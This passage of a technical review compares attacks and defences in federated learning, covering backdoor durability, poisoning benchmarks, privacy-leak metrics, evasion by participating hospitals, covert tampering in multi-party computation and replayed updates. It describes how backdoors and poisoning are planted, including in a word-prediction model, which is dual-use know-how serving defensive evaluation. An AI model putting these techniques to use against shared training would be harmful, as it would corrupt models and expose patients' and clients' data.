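Neurotoxin lasted longer in every row, by a factor of 1.6 to 4.1. Both versions had the same small effect on clean accuracy, so an operator watching only that figure could not have told them apart. The noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan by a larger proportion, probably because the weights Neurotoxin uses normally receive little disturbance.

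Lifespan and the success rate after a fixed number of rounds can rank two backdoors differently. Suppose one backdoor's success rate stays at 90 per cent for 40 rounds and then drops to zero, while another's falls to 45 per cent at once and stays there. Their lifespans are 40 and 0 rounds, but after 50 rounds only the second backdoor still works. Which measure matters depends on when the operator releases the model. Durability matters less to an attacker who can renew the backdoor in every round.

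### Measuring a loss of privacy

Reconstruction scores compare a recovered record with the original. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is

10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio can mislead because it compares pixels at the same position. If the original image has alternating black (0) and white (1) columns, a reconstruction shifted sideways by one column is wrong by 1 at every pixel and scores 0 decibels, although anyone would recognise it. A plain grey rectangle reveals nothing about the pattern but scores higher, at 6 decibels, because it is wrong by only 0.5 at every pixel, a mean squared error of 0.25. Text scores have similar faults. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it rates "the dog bit the man" as a perfect match for "the man bit the dog".

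Averages over a batch hide the worst case. If an attack recovers one picture of ten at 40 decibels and the rest at 8, its average is 11.2. An attack that recovers all ten at 12 decibels has a better average, but perhaps none of its pictures is clear enough to identify anyone, so the first attack may be the greater threat to a patient's privacy.

Membership inference raises the same problem. Suppose two attacks each test 1,000 people whose records were in the training data and 1,000 whose records were not:

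| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members it flags | 600 | 100 |
| Non-members it flags | 400 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 99% |
| The same, if only 1 person in 100 is a member | 1.5% | 50% |

Attack A has the higher accuracy, but its flags are little better than guesses. Attack B finds few members, but its flags are nearly always right. Researchers can show this difference by fixing a low false positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent, and reporting the share of members found at that rate, which is 10 per cent for attack B. To compare the two fairly, they would have to make attack A stricter until it had the same false positive rate, then measure the share of members it still found. They would also need far more than 1,000 non-members, because the 0.1 per cent rate here comes from one person wrongly flagged. Dang and colleagues list the same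 measure for intrusion detectors, which also look for rare events.

### Concealment and cost

Detection errors are one measure of how well an attack is hidden. Khan and colleagues designed an attack to evade FLDetector, a defence that predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients that stray too far from the prediction. The attack keeps malicious updates close to the prediction, and was tested on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Under FedSGD, the detector missed every malicious client and wrongly flagged 36 of the 80 honest ones (45 per cent), so the defence removed honest data and left the poisoned updates in.

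The number of clients an attack needs is the simplest measure of its cost. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that in a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, model replacement needed only 8 compromised participants to reach a 50 per cent success rate, while data poisoning needed 400. At the $100 per compromised client that Mozaffari and colleagues assumed, model replacement would cost $800 and data poisoning $40,000. However, model replacement requires control of the training software, while data poisoning requires only false data.

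Computing time varies even more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on digits, a client running the Fang attack took 97 times as long as one training normally, because the attack repeatedly simulates Krum. Defences such as Krum and the median took 15 to 53 times as long as a plain mean. DeepSight, which examines the structure and outputs of each client's model, took 1.71 million times as long as the mean. A plain mean takes almost no time, so a factor of 50 is usually harmless. If the mean took a thousandth of a second, the median would take no more than about a twentieth of a second, but DeepSight would take about 28 minutes per round.

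### A benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences

Researchers usually test a new attack or defence against a handful of others, in a setting they choose. Zhang and colleagues instead ran every combination of 15 attacks and 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, for 2,040 settings in total. The datasets were MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10. The algorithms were FedSGD and FedOpt. In FedOpt, clients take several local steps and the server applies its own learning rate to the average change. Zhang and colleagues set that rate to 1, so their FedOpt amounts to FedAvg with equally weighted clients. All clients took part in every round.

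The table lists the three most damaging untargeted attacks in each setting, with the remaining accuracy averaged over the defences.

| Data and algorithm | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, FedSGD | Sign flipping 51.5%, Gaussian 58.0%, inner product manipulation 67.3% | Min-Sum 26.0%, Min-Max 27.6%, A Little Is Enough 31.6% |
| Digits, FedOpt | A Little Is Enough 53.1%, Gaussian 65.0%, inner product manipulation 71.2% | Min-Sum 24.5%, Min-Max 35.2%, inner product manipulation 45.0% |
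| CIFAR10, FedSGD | Gaussian 52.1%, Fang 53.3%, sign flipping 57.8% | Fang 29.1%, Gaussian 42.8%, sign flipping 44.9% |
| CIFAR10, FedOpt | Gaussian 53.8%, sign flipping 57.4%, Fang 64.9% | Gaussian 52.4%, Fang 54.8%, sign flipping 56.8% |

On CIFAR10, the same three attacks do the most damage in every setting. On digits, the ranking under FedSGD changes completely when the data become non-IID. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Min-Max and Min-Sum are among the best attacks on non-IID data. This is true for digits, but on CIFAR10 both did much less damage than the Fang attack. They also write that all the untargeted attacks do more damage under FedSGD than under FedOpt. This holds for averages over all the settings, but on IID digits the A Little Is Enough attack left accuracy at 88.7 per cent under FedSGD and only 53.1 per cent under FedOpt.

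Overall, Zhang and colleagues rate the Gaussian attack, sign flipping and the Fang attack as the most effective. This seems to contradict other work. Khan and colleagues count random noise and sign flipping among the naive attacks that make a defence look stronger than it is, and the Gaussian attack was harmless in Fang and colleagues' experiment. But Fang and colleagues used a version that fits its noise to the honest updates, while the version in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark does not.

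Averaging over defences explains much of the rest. Several of the 17 defences look only for particular patterns and let large, crude errors through. Suppose a crude attack leaves 10 per cent accuracy under a plain mean and 90 under the median, while a subtler one leaves 60 under both. The crude attack has the lower average accuracy, 50 per cent against 60, but the subtler one does far more damage to an operator who uses the median. The benchmark's average describes an attack's expected effect against a defence chosen at random, so an operator who has picked a good defence needs the figures for that defence.

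BadNets, the simplest of the backdoor attacks, had the highest success rates. It adds a trigger to some of the training pictures and changes their labels, and it succeeded 73 per cent of the time on digits and 74 per cent on CIFAR10. The distributed backdoor attack averaged 40 per cent on digits and 63 per cent on CIFAR10, and Neurotoxin averaged 52 and 26 per cent. These figures don't refute the papers that introduced the two newer attacks, because both attacks had shown their advantage in how long a backdoor survived without the malicious clients. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this, and the malicious clients in their benchmark took part in every round.

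### How the defences ranked

The next table shows the average accuracy preserved against the untargeted attacks, and how often backdoors succeeded, for five defences and the plain mean.

| Rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, CIFAR10 | Backdoor success, digits | Backdoor success, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
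| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |

FLTrust preserved the most accuracy on both datasets, but it has an advantage over the other defences because its server holds a small clean dataset resembling the clients' data. The server computes its own update from this dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point the same way. Operators without such a dataset can't use FLTrust. FLAME, which groups updates by direction, shortens long ones and adds noise, did reasonably well on every measure. Krum preserved less accuracy than the plain mean on digits but stopped nearly all backdoors on CIFAR10, so whether it is a good defence depends on the measure and the dataset.

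The training algorithm can change a defence's rank as much as it can change an attack's. On non-IID digits, FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients that resemble one another, preserved 81.1 per cent accuracy under FedSGD, second only to FLTrust, but 41.5 per cent under FedOpt, where it came second from last.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the malicious fraction on digits. When it rose from 10 to 48 per cent, average accuracy fell by about 35 points under Krum and 20 under FLAME, but by about 1 under FLTrust and divide-and-conquer. The tables don't report the spread between repeated runs, so small gaps, such as the one between 57.3 and 57.9 per cent for two attacks on digits, aren't enough to rank the attacks.

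### What non-IID data change

Non-IID data make training harder even without an attacker, so the resulting loss of accuracy must be subtracted to isolate the attack's effect. In the benchmark, average accuracy on digits under FedSGD without an attack was 96.9 per cent for IID data and 93.7 per cent for non-IID data. Min-Sum reduced these to 87.9 and 26.0 per cent, a loss of 9 points on IID data and almost 68 on non-IID data. The Gaussian attack showed the opposite pattern, reducing accuracy by 39 points on IID data but only 28 on non-IID data. Min-Sum hides malicious updates within the variation among honest ones, so it does more damage when honest updates are more spread out. Gaussian noise doesn't depend on hiding in this way.

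Defences also preserved less accuracy when the data was non-IID. On digits under FedSGD, accuracy fell from 94.4 to 55.0 per cent with FLAME and from 91.9 to 52.3 per cent with the median. With FLTrust it fell only from 95.4 to 88.3 per cent, because FLTrust compares updates with the server's own rather than with each other.

Non-IID data has no consistent effect on the success of backdoors. In the same setting, it raised BadNets' success rate from 50 to 90 per cent and lowered the distributed attack's from 45 to 18 per cent. Dang and colleagues cite an experiment in which some backdoors became less effective as the data grew more uneven, but they warn against treating this as general protection. In that experiment, uneven data also made honest and malicious updates overfit in similar ways, which weakened defences that look for overfitting.

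"Non-IID" also covers different conditions. One common method, which Khan and colleagues trace to Fang and colleagues, divides the clients into one group per class and gives each group extra examples of its class, so clients within a group have similar data. The other common method draws each client's share of every class from a Dirichlet distribution, and the clients differ more when its parameter α is smaller. Some clients then have many more examples than others, and some lack whole classes, as in natural datasets. On pictures of clothing, with each method at its most uneven setting, the Fang attack cut the trimmed mean's accuracy from 84 to 75 per cent with grouped data and from 86 to 59 per cent with Dirichlet data.

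### Faults in 50 defence papers

Khan and colleagues found six common faults in the experiments of the 50 defence papers they reviewed:

| Fault | Share of papers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Data that are easy to defend | About 30% used MNIST | Attacks look weak whatever the defence |
| The same distribution for every client | About 50% | Malicious updates stand out more than they would in practice |
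| A slow training algorithm, FedSGD | About 40% | The attacker has more rounds in which to do damage |
| No test with very many devices | 76% | Costs and realistic malicious fractions go unexamined |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | The defence never meets an attacker who adapts to it |
| No results for individual clients | 96% | Large losses for some clients disappear in the average |

Khan and colleagues write in their abstract that about 30 per cent of the papers used MNIST alone. In the main text they write only that MNIST accounts for 30 per cent of the papers, so the share that used no other dataset may be lower.

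Re-tests of three defences, usually with 20 per cent of clients malicious, measured how much the faults matter. The trimmed mean lost less than 1 per cent accuracy on MNIST under FedAvg and up to 50 per cent on CIFAR10. When attackers made small changes to their data, FLDetector found every malicious client on digits and clothing but none on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwriting from real people, where honest updates differ more.

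The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after an attack. It stores the clients' past updates and uses them to estimate what training would have produced without the malicious clients, asking for fresh updates only occasionally. On MNIST it restored accuracy from 80 to 91 per cent, against 92 before the attack. On FEMNIST and CIFAR10 it ended 11 and 19 points short. Khan and colleagues also compared it with starting again without the malicious clients, and in one test with the same number of fresh updates, starting again reached about 80 per cent accuracy and FedRecover about 76. Comparing FedRecover with starting again would have been more useful to an operator than testing it on another dataset.

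Three case studies are too few to show how many of the 50 papers reached wrong conclusions. The advice to prefer FedAvg to FedSGD also needs qualifying, because FedAvg, though more realistic, gives defences against untargeted attacks an easier test. One attack on MNIST reduced accuracy from 96 to 81 per cent over 2,000 rounds with FedSGD, but the same attack reduced it only from 98 to 96 per cent over 50 rounds with FedAvg. For backdoor defences, FedAvg is the harder test, since Zhang and colleagues found that most backdoors work better when clients take several local steps.

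### Two studies of one defence

Dang and colleagues show that small differences between studies can make their results incomparable. They describe two studies of centred clipping, a defence that limits how far each update can depart from the previous round's result. Both used CIFAR10, FedAvg and the same four kinds of attack.

| | Li and colleagues | Alharbi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Non-IID data | Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 |
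| Malicious clients | 25% | A varying number |
| Measure | Accuracy | Error |
| A Little Is Enough | 59.3% | About 90% with more than 12 attackers |
| Label flipping | 52.4% | About 90% with more than 12 attackers |

Error is easily converted to accuracy (an error of 90 per cent is an accuracy of 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes), but the other differences between the studies remain. Alharbi and colleagues had less uneven data but worse results, so some other difference, perhaps the number of attackers, must have had a larger effect. Experimenters can also run the same named attack with different settings. In Li and colleagues' study, inner product manipulation reduced accuracy to 57.0 per cent when its strength ε was 0.5 and to 10 per cent when ε was 100.

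Each study can still support its own conclusions. Li and colleagues changed only the data, and accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack fell from 78.5 per cent on IID data to 59.3 per cent on non-IID data. Dang and colleagues ask researchers to report how they divided the data, the value of α, how the server samples clients, the malicious fraction and the random seeds, so that others can repeat the experiment exactly.

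### When "more effective" is justified

A claim that one attack is more effective than another should specify the effect and the setting, and compare the attack with a fair baseline. The Neurotoxin study comes close to a model example. Zhang, Panda and colleagues added one step to an existing attack and kept the task, the number of attacked rounds and the server's defence the same. They measured the effect they claimed to improve, and the improvement appeared with every trigger in the main task. This justifies the claim that Neurotoxin backdoors last longer than ordinary ones when the server limits the length of updates. It doesn't justify calling Neurotoxin the stronger attack, because BadNets had a higher average success rate in the benchmark while the attackers were present.

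A fair comparison requires tuning each attack with equal care. Zhang and colleagues used the settings from each attack's original paper where possible, and A Little Is Enough then had almost no effect on IID photographs. They attribute this to a shift that was too small for the dataset and needed adjusting by hand. The result therefore reflects the published setting more than the best the attack can do. A fair comparison also gives attackers the same knowledge and control of the same number of clients.

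General claims about which attack is more effective are strongest when the attacks rank in the same order across settings. Averaged over 17 defences, sign flipping left accuracy 10 to 49 points lower than the mimic attack did in all eight combinations of dataset, algorithm and data division, so it can be called more effective at reducing average accuracy across those defences. The Fang attack reduced accuracy more than A Little Is Enough in six of the eight combinations and less in the other two, both on digits, so a claim about that pair has to name the setting. An average can hide an attack that defeats only one defence, so an operator who runs a single defence should check even the consistent results against that defence.

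## Combinations of knowledge, model and effect that are little studied

The benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences tested only the poisoning of image classifiers. Surveys have a wider scope, so counting the attacks they cite gives a rough idea of which combinations of attacker knowledge, learning model and effect researchers have rarely studied.

### A grid of attacks

The survey by Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues is a good starting point because it gives the knowledge an attacker needs for nearly every privacy attack it describes. The grid below counts the works it cites. An insider can see the model, the updates or a participant's data during training, while an outsider sees only the finished model's outputs. A work counts under "tree or linear" only if the survey names such a model.

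| Effect | Neural or unnamed model, insider | Neural or unnamed model, outsider | Tree or linear model, insider | Tree or linear model, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning and backdoors | More than 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evasion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction of data | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Membership inference | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Property inference | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three privacy rows cover 25 works, two of which appear in two cells. Thirteen of the 20 cells are empty, but not all of them need filling. Some combinations are infeasible, such as poisoning of training by an outsider who sees only outputs. Others are of little interest to this field because an outsider attacks a finished model in much the same way however its owners trained it. Membership inference against trees seems more likely to have been neglected, because Di Gennaro and colleagues have since recovered large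 parts of patients' records from federated trees. A survey's scope can also leave a cell empty. Zhang and Zhu poisoned support vector machines in 2020, but their system had no server and falls outside most definitions of federated learning.

The survey dates from 2022, and newer surveys still leave some combinations uncovered. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into targeted, untargeted, three kinds of inference, and reconstruction. Its summary table has columns for attacks by participants and by servers but none for outsiders, although the paper lists end users among the possible attackers. The table also has no row for evasion and doesn't record the type of model. According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), poisoning dominated research on security attacks, especially in 2023 and 2024, while evasion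 appeared only in the later years.

Learning methods also get uneven attention. Supeksala and colleagues compared eight earlier surveys in the 2024 version of their review, and five of the eight discuss attacks and defences. Of those five, four cover reinforcement learning, three supervised learning, three unsupervised learning and only one semi-supervised learning.

### What 15 surveys omit

Dang and colleagues rated 15 surveys published between 2020 and 2026 on how fully they cover five topics. Their ratings add up as follows:

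| Topic | Substantial | Partial | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and trust | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Differences between clients | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Attacks and defences | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Privacy and protected computation | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Deployment, evaluation and governance | 1 | 12 | 2 |

Eight surveys cover attacks and defences substantially, but none gives the same attention to differences between clients or to protected computation, which means methods that let machines calculate with data or updates they can't read. A reader of any one of these surveys could therefore learn how the defence Krum works without learning much about why non-IID data weaken it, or how to run it on updates that the server can't see.

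These ratings are Dang and colleagues' own judgements of relative emphasis, and only their own survey gets full marks on every topic. Their comparison also has no column for the type of learning model, so it can't show the gap for trees and linear models.

### Limited knowledge and tabular data

Research on trained models suggests that attackers' limited knowledge does not explain why those cells are empty. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of evasion against models trained on tables, such as loan applications or network logs. Of the 61 attacks in these studies, 32 were black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box. Some of the targets were neural networks, so these counts are not limited to attacks on trees. Attacks on models that predict a quantity are also rare in the review, where 58 of the 61 attacks target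 classifiers.

Evading a tabular model is harder than changing a few pixels because the altered record must still make sense. A loan applicant can't change a date of birth, and total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. If someone raises the mortgage figure by 1,000 and doesn't change the total, a simple check will reject the record.

Vertical federated learning could make it harder to check that related columns add up. If one company holds the mortgage figure and another holds the total, neither can do this without a joint calculation. But a dishonest company can alter only its own columns, so it has fewer values to manipulate. The number of studies of centrally trained models doesn't show which effect is larger.

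### Evasion by a client that helped train the model

A client can train honestly and then use its copy of the model to prepare inputs that fool the model. Robust aggregation does not prevent this, because none of the client's updates is malicious. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) notes that access to the weights allows highly effective white-box attacks, but it treats adversarial examples as a kind of poisoning. This classification may be one reason why evasion by participants has no clear place in the literature.

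In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) tested the attack with three clients, non-IID data and FedAvg. They trained a convolutional network for 50 rounds on brain scans or lymph node images. Each client then took a turn as the attacker, with 100 test images. The attacker knew the network's design, the shared weights and its own data, but couldn't see or change the other clients' data.

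The simplest method they used changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error:

altered image = image + ε · sign(gradient of the error for each pixel)

Suppose a model reports a tumour when 2a − 3b is above zero, where a and b are two pixels. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.1, so it reports a tumour. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.03 lowers a to 0.47 and raises b to 0.33. The score falls to −0.05, and the model no longer reports a tumour. The effects of these small changes add up, and a real scan has thousands of pixels.

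A stronger method applies projected gradient descent, which some backdoor attackers use on a model's weights, to the pixels of an image. With this method, Darzi and colleagues obtained these averages over the three clients:

| Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Labels changed, 20 steps | Labels changed, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma (brain scans) | 84.1% | 27.5% | 33.0% |
| Glioma (brain scans) | 61.8% | 51.8% | 63.8% |
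| Lymph node tissue | 77.0% | 61.0% | 82.3% |

Forty steps on a batch of images took 7 to 11 seconds, so the attack takes little computing time. An attack counted as successful if it changed the model's label, even if the original label was wrong. The glioma model was wrong about 38 per cent of the time without an attack, so some of the changes may have corrected its mistakes. Differential privacy somewhat reduced the attack's effect on other clients, but Darzi and colleagues don't consider it a reliable defence.

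The paper also reports that altered images transferred from the attacker's model to the other clients' models at average rates of 75 to 91 per cent. Transfer matters if each hospital adjusts the shared model to its own patients. If they all use it unchanged, the attacker already has an exact copy.

The experiment doesn't measure how much the attacker gained by taking part, since no outsider attacked the same models for comparison. The networks were also small. A possible motive is insurance fraud, since a dishonest hospital could alter scans to support false claims. Darzi and colleagues suggest that clients with more varied data and preprocessing would be harder to attack together, though variety can also make the shared model less accurate.

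### Attacks inside encrypted joint computation

In secure multi-party computation, data owners split every number into random shares and give each share to a different server. The servers train a model on the shares, and no server can read the data or the weights. Many such systems are only passively secure, meaning they protect the data as long as every server follows the protocol. Operators accept this because protection against cheating requires more computation, and because they expect cheating to damage the model's accuracy and be detected.

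*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) shows that when servers multiply two hidden numbers, a dishonest server can add an error of its choice to the result. For example, two servers might hold the product 12 as shares of 20 and −8. If the second server changes its share to −5, the product becomes 15, even though that server never learned that it was 12.

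The attacker must choose its errors without seeing the model, so it knows less than even an ordinary federated client. For logistic regression, the attacker trains its own model on similar data, computes the gradient that would plant a backdoor in it, and adds that gradient to the hidden gradient. Simple models trained on similar data end up with similar weights, so the added gradient also works on the hidden model. On three datasets, the backdoor succeeded at least 99.9 per cent of the time, and average accuracy fell by at most 2.3 per cent.

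Gradients taken from another model don't work on neural networks, because two networks can behave identically with very different weights. Jagielski and colleagues instead overwrote one neuron so that it responded mainly to the trigger, and gave it a strong connection to the target class. On shopping records, this backdoor always succeeded, while accuracy fell from 55 to 51 per cent.

The same weakness exposes private data by letting an attacker detect whether a record was in the training data. Unusual records are easier to detect than ordinary ones, so the attacker makes an ordinary record look unusual. During training, the attacker forces the model to treat the record as a strong example of an arbitrary class, and later checks whether the model gives that record an odd prediction. The table shows the share of training records identified when the attacker wrongly flags one in 1,000 records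 that were not in the training data.

| Data and model | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures, logistic regression | 0.18% | 4.8% |
| Clothing pictures, neural network | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Texas (tabular records), logistic regression | 3.0% | 76.0% |
| Texas (tabular records), neural network | 0.8% | 46.6% |
| Shopping records, logistic regression | 1.9% | 4.5% |
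| Shopping records, neural network | 0.4% | 6.0% |

Not all the attacks were covert. An attacker who multiplied one picture's gradient by about 10,000 in the last batch could recover the picture from the finished weights, with an average pixel error of 1.7 per cent for logistic regression. But this reduced the model's accuracy to 10 per cent, the level of guessing, which any operator would notice. Even the membership attack lowered the neural network's accuracy on shopping records by about 8 points.

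Jagielski and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator that calculated with unencrypted numbers, so the tests show how the permitted errors can affect a model but do not demonstrate an attack on working software. A protocol designed to withstand cheating servers would block the errors. The study adds to the few attacks on linear models that require little knowledge. It also identifies a kind of knowledge that the usual lists omit, which is the order of the training data. To attack a particular person's record, the attacker must know when the servers will process it. Otherwise, it can attack only whichever record comes up.

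### Attacks that supply each other's knowledge

Most studies test one attack at a time, but the result of one attack can be the knowledge that another needs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, combined pairs of attacks on finished image classifiers. The supporting attack can help the main one while the attacker prepares it, while it runs, or when the attacker interprets the result. For one network trained on CIFAR10, they report these accuracies:

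| Main attack | Supporting attack | Alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring an attribute of one record | Property inference | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Membership inference | Adversarial examples | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Property inference | Adversarial examples | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Membership inference, with some training data known | Property inference | 63.1% | 66.9% |

In the first pair, the attacker uses property inference to learn how common the attribute is in the training data, and uses that to assemble a balanced set of examples for its own classifier. In the second pair, the attacker measures how much noise is needed to change the model's answer, because this amount differs between training records and new ones. The last pair gained less than 4 points, so combining attacks doesn't always help much.

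Liu and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks during training, but researchers have already combined such attacks, using one to help another. Three of the six membership studies in the grid use data reconstruction to get more examples for the membership attack. Raj P V and colleagues describe a client that behaves honestly while it trains a generative network to imitate other clients' data, then poisons the model with the imitations. Conversely, one property inference attack in the grid poisons the data to make the model leak more information. The grid classifies each attack by its final effect, so it does not show these links, or that blocking reconstruction might also weaken a poisoning attack.

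### Random numbers, messages and timing

Training uses random numbers to shuffle data, set the starting weights and generate the noise for differential privacy. Computers usually produce them with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so anyone who knows the formula and the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined how popular machine learning frameworks generate these numbers. They found seeds based on fixed text or the system clock, and privacy noise drawn from generators that are not cryptographically secure.

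Suppose a client computes a gradient of 0.8 for one weight, adds noise of 1.37 and sends 2.17. An attacker who can regenerate the noise can subtract it and recover 0.8 exactly. If the seed is the time in seconds and the attacker knows the day, the attacker has only 86,400 seeds to try. The noise would still pass statistical tests and the operator would still report the same ε, but the client would have no protection against this attacker.

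Prabhu and colleagues also list attacks that tamper with the software that supplies the random numbers. An attacker could reorder the training data to plant a backdoor, choose starting weights that slow learning, or bias which neurons are randomly switched off so that the model neglects certain classes. Their study covers machine learning in general and doesn't test these attacks on distributed training. But a predictable shuffle would reveal the order of the data, which the covert membership attack needs to target a chosen record.

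Attacks on messages and timing require even less knowledge of the model. If the server waits for every client, one slow client can hold up a round. If it doesn't wait, it has to accept updates computed from old weights, and Dang and colleagues warn that this makes replayed messages a risk and misbehaviour harder to trace. Suppose a model has one weight w and error ½w², so the gradient is w. At w = 4 an honest client sends a gradient of 4, and someone on the network records the message. After training has reached the best value, w = 0, the attacker resends the message, and with a learning rate of 0.25 the weight moves to −1. The attacker doesn't need to decrypt the message, and any signature on it would still be valid because an honest client sent the original. The server could reject the replay only by checking a round number included in the message.

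Surveys tend to leave attacks on messages between machines to network engineers. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues treat the interception of messages as a matter of communication protocols and concentrate on insiders. Zhang and Zhu are an exception, since they separate attacks on learning from attacks on the network and test both. Although this division is convenient for researchers, an attacker who damages a model by delaying or repeating messages is attacking both the learning and the network.

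### Ranking the gaps by risk

A list of gaps doesn't show which ones matter. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a method that scores attacks on a particular system from 0 to 10. The system's owner answers questions about what a given attacker could do and how much harm would follow, and the software looks up success rates in published research. For an attack carried out digitally, the score is roughly

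risk = 10 · feasibility · success rate · harm

where each factor lies between 0 and 1. For a system that ranks customer reviews, the highest score was 5.98, for an attacker who posts variations of a review and watches where each appears. Training the model on adversarial examples would cut that attack's success to 30 per cent, which lowers the score to about 1.8. The formula printed for harm multiplies terms of the form (1 − severity), so it would fall as severity rose. The description says the opposite, and the intended formula is presumably 1 minus that product.

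Three experts gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across six systems. They saw the method's answers before rating them, which may have made it easier to agree. None of the six system descriptions mentions training by several organisations.

Estimating the success rate is the main obstacle to scoring little-studied attacks. If the literature contains no exact match, the scoring method uses figures from the most similar attacks. Computer vision accounts for 56 per cent of the publications in its dataset, and integrity attacks for over 80 per cent of the records. Only 4 per cent of the records concern availability, so there would be few relevant figures for scoring a replay attack.

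The ranking can be uncertain even when the success rate has been measured. If a hospital network rates evasion by a member at 0.9 for feasibility and 0.8 for harm, Darzi and colleagues' results for 40 steps give a score of 5.9 for lymph node images but 2.4 for meningioma scans.

Setting the success rate to 1 in the same formula gives the highest possible score for an attack that nobody has measured. If the network rated message replay at 0.5 for feasibility and 0.6 for harm, the score could not exceed 3.0. That maximum is well below the score for evasion on lymph node images but above that for evasion on meningioma scans. A network that reads only tissue samples could therefore reasonably test for evasion first, while one that reads only brain scans would have to measure the replay attack before it could rank the two.
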